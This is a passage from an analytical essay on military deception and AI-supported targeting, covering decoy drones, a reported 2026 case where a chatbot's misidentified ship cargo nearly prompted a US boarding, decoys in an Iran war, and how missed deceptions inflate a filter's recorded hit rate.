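Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in the air. Since 2024 it has mixed unarmed drones called Gerbera and Parodiya, made of foam and wood, with armed ones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which makes its radar echo strong enough to resemble an armed drone's, so defenders treat it as a threat. According to War on the Rocks, media have reported that half of the drones launched are decoys, and each decoy costs less than $10,000. Western surface-to-air interceptors cost from several hundred thousand to several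 million dollars each.

If half of all drones are decoys, deception is far more common than in the earlier example, where one recommendation in 1,000 rested on it. An alert from a filter with a 90 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would then be right about 99 percent of the time. Whether the defenders should hold their fire still depends on the cost of the interceptor. Suppose an armed drone that gets through does $1 million of damage and every interceptor hits. With a $500,000 interceptor, holding fire makes sense if the chance of a decoy is above 50 percent. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,500. At that price the chance would have to exceed 99.75 percent, so the defenders should shoot even when the filter flags the drone as a decoy.

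Cheap interceptors can partly replace a filter by reducing what the enemy gains from deception. They help less if defenders are short of crews or running out of interceptors.

Ground decoys can easily cost more than the weapons they attract. High-quality inflatable vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000, while Ukraine can mass-produce a small attack drone for about $400, not counting its explosive and a special sensor. The War on the Rocks article argues that a decoy can still be worthwhile if it diverts attention from a real movement. It also predicts that a new decoy may fool a classifier only until the enemy has confirmed examples for training. The article leaves open how long this would take, and the classifiers' decisions are not public.

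Accounts of larger operations come mainly from the side that won. In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the village of Nove, and the corps's commander called deception a key factor. The corps had a special unit create a false picture with fake signatures. But it had also attacked Russian drone crews and imposed strict information silence, and its deputy commander says its electronic-warfare systems helped suppress around 20,000 Russian drones. Outsiders cannot tell how much the deception contributed.

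Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe an earlier attack near the village of Lyptsi, in December 2024, in which drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The loudspeakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to suggest that soldiers were there. Ground robots and small drones then attacked elsewhere and captured a section of trench. The surprise of facing robots might have been enough for the attack to succeed, so judging whether the loudspeakers helped would require knowing whether the Russians moved troops or fired towards the voices.

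### The Chinese cargo ship

The best-known recent false assessment apparently occurred without enemy involvement. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources.

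An analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific, in Hawaii, was examining information about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot for help. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot was wrong, and called off the operation.

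It is unclear what made them look again. It may have been a routine review or one sceptical officer. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about which checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation. The case shows that a late human check can work, but it gives no reason to expect one to work next time. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

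A filter that tested only the inputs would probably have missed this error. The false statement first appeared in the chatbot's answer, so the manifest and the intercepted signals may all have been genuine. A custody record would have been more useful. If the report had kept a label identifying the chatbot as the source of the cargo identification, the officers who received it would have known which claim to check, and against which documents. The second use of AI made that claim harder to spot by giving it the format of ordinary intelligence.

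Under the pause rule, checking was clearly justified here too. A cargo ship moves slowly, so an extra hour of checking would have done little harm, while boarding it by mistake might have started a fight with China. If the mistake were 1,000 times as harmful as the delay, a check would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeded 0.1 percent. The chance is that high even without an alert. Decisions of this kind should always wait until someone has traced the main claim to its source.

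None of the reports mentions an attempt to deceive the United States. But an enemy who wanted to cause such a confrontation would have learned from the case that a plausible false claim about a ship's cargo can spread far before anyone questions it.

### Decoys in the Iran war

The war with Iran is the first in which the United States has used Maven on such a scale, so it should be the best test of how AI-supported targeting copes with decoys, but little public information exists. US officials do not know how many of the launchers they destroyed were dummies, according to a New York Times report summarised in Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says*. The Pentagon had by then announced strikes on 11,000 targets in five weeks. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, which covers the same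 report, adds that the dummy sites may have drawn strikes away from real ones.

If commanders do not know how many of the targets they destroyed were decoys, they cannot be sure how much of the enemy's force remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran began with 300 to 500 launchers and that US forces destroyed 200 objects that looked like launchers. If 20 to 60 percent of these were decoys, the strikes destroyed 80 to 160 real launchers, leaving Iran with 140 to 420. A commander could hardly tell from this range whether the campaign was nearly finished. Iran has also dug out launchers that strikes had buried, so some of the real ones counted as destroyed may have returned to service.

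The reports mention no alerts. The targeting software may have flagged many dummies that US forces then left alone, or it may have flagged none. US commanders may have struck some suspected dummies on purpose, because missing a real launcher would have been worse than wasting a bomb. These officials' accounts are good evidence that decoys were used, but the reports contain no figure from which to estimate a hit rate.

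A fake image that spread in March 2026 seemed to show a bomb crater in an Iranian decoy, the outline of an aircraft painted at an airfield. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026) describes how fact-checkers exposed it. They found an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from one of its AI models, and a commercial detector gave a 99.8 percent probability that the image was AI-generated. They also noticed that the aircraft were identical and too large for the buildings beside them. The watermark is the strongest of these clues, but it helps only when the forger uses a model that adds one and the mark survives.

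An analyst deceived by a fake like this would conclude that Iran had fooled US forces, and might then doubt strikes that had hit real aircraft.

Exposing the image did not settle whether Iran had painted decoys elsewhere. On 4 March, Israel's military released a video of a strike on what appeared to be an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers argued it was only a painting, while others thought the smoke's movement showed a real target, according to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*. Manojlović found no official confirmation that it was a decoy.

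US forces have also used decoys in this war. Wreckage found in Iran is the clearest evidence so far that they have launched the ADM-160, a small flying decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026, *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*). The wreckage proves that the decoys flew, but not that they fooled an Iranian radar operator.

Reports attribute the strike on a school in Minab to outdated intelligence, a different kind of failure that a deception filter might not flag. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target.

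### Deceptions that leave no record

These deceptions became public for reasons that won't always apply. Egypt's exercises ended in an attack, the man who made the fake call at Pokrovsk wrote about it, and satellites happened to photograph the places where some of the false warships were supposed to be. But a dummy launcher that explodes convincingly may stay in the records as a real launcher destroyed.

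This selection problem makes a filter's recorded hit rate higher than its true one. Suppose a filter catches 40 of 100 deceptions. If people later discover a quarter of the 60 it missed, the record will contain 40 catches and 15 misses, a hit rate of 73 percent instead of 40. The table shows how the recorded rate changes with the share of misses discovered.

| Share of missed deceptions that later come to light | Recorded hit rate when the true rate is 40% |
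|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| A quarter | 73% |
| One in ten | 87% |
| None | 100% |

The better the enemy's deceptions are, the fewer of them will be discovered, so a perfect record could mean either that the filter is excellent or that the enemy is skilled enough to avoid detection.

Public accounts of war have other biases, some of which work in the opposite direction. Near-disasters make the news, while an alert that prevents a bad strike usually stays secret. People who deceive an enemy may boast about it or keep silent so that they can do it again. Analysts have also paid little attention to deception. Ryan and Singer estimate that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine have explored it.

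An armed force can partly correct its records for missed deceptions by comparing the filter's catches with those from a separate search. Suppose the filter has caught 40 deceptions. Inspectors who choose sites without looking at the filter's results find 20 deceptions, 8 of which the filter had flagged. This suggests that the filter catches about 40 percent of deceptions and that there were about 100 in all. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

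The estimate is reliable only if the two searches miss different things. Suppose there were also 50 decoys so good that neither the filter nor the inspectors could recognise them. The calculation would still give a hit rate of 40 percent, although the true rate would be 40 in 150, or 27 percent.

Inspectors will find nothing fake in a deception like Egypt's exercises. Historians often learn about such plans only when they can read the enemy's documents.
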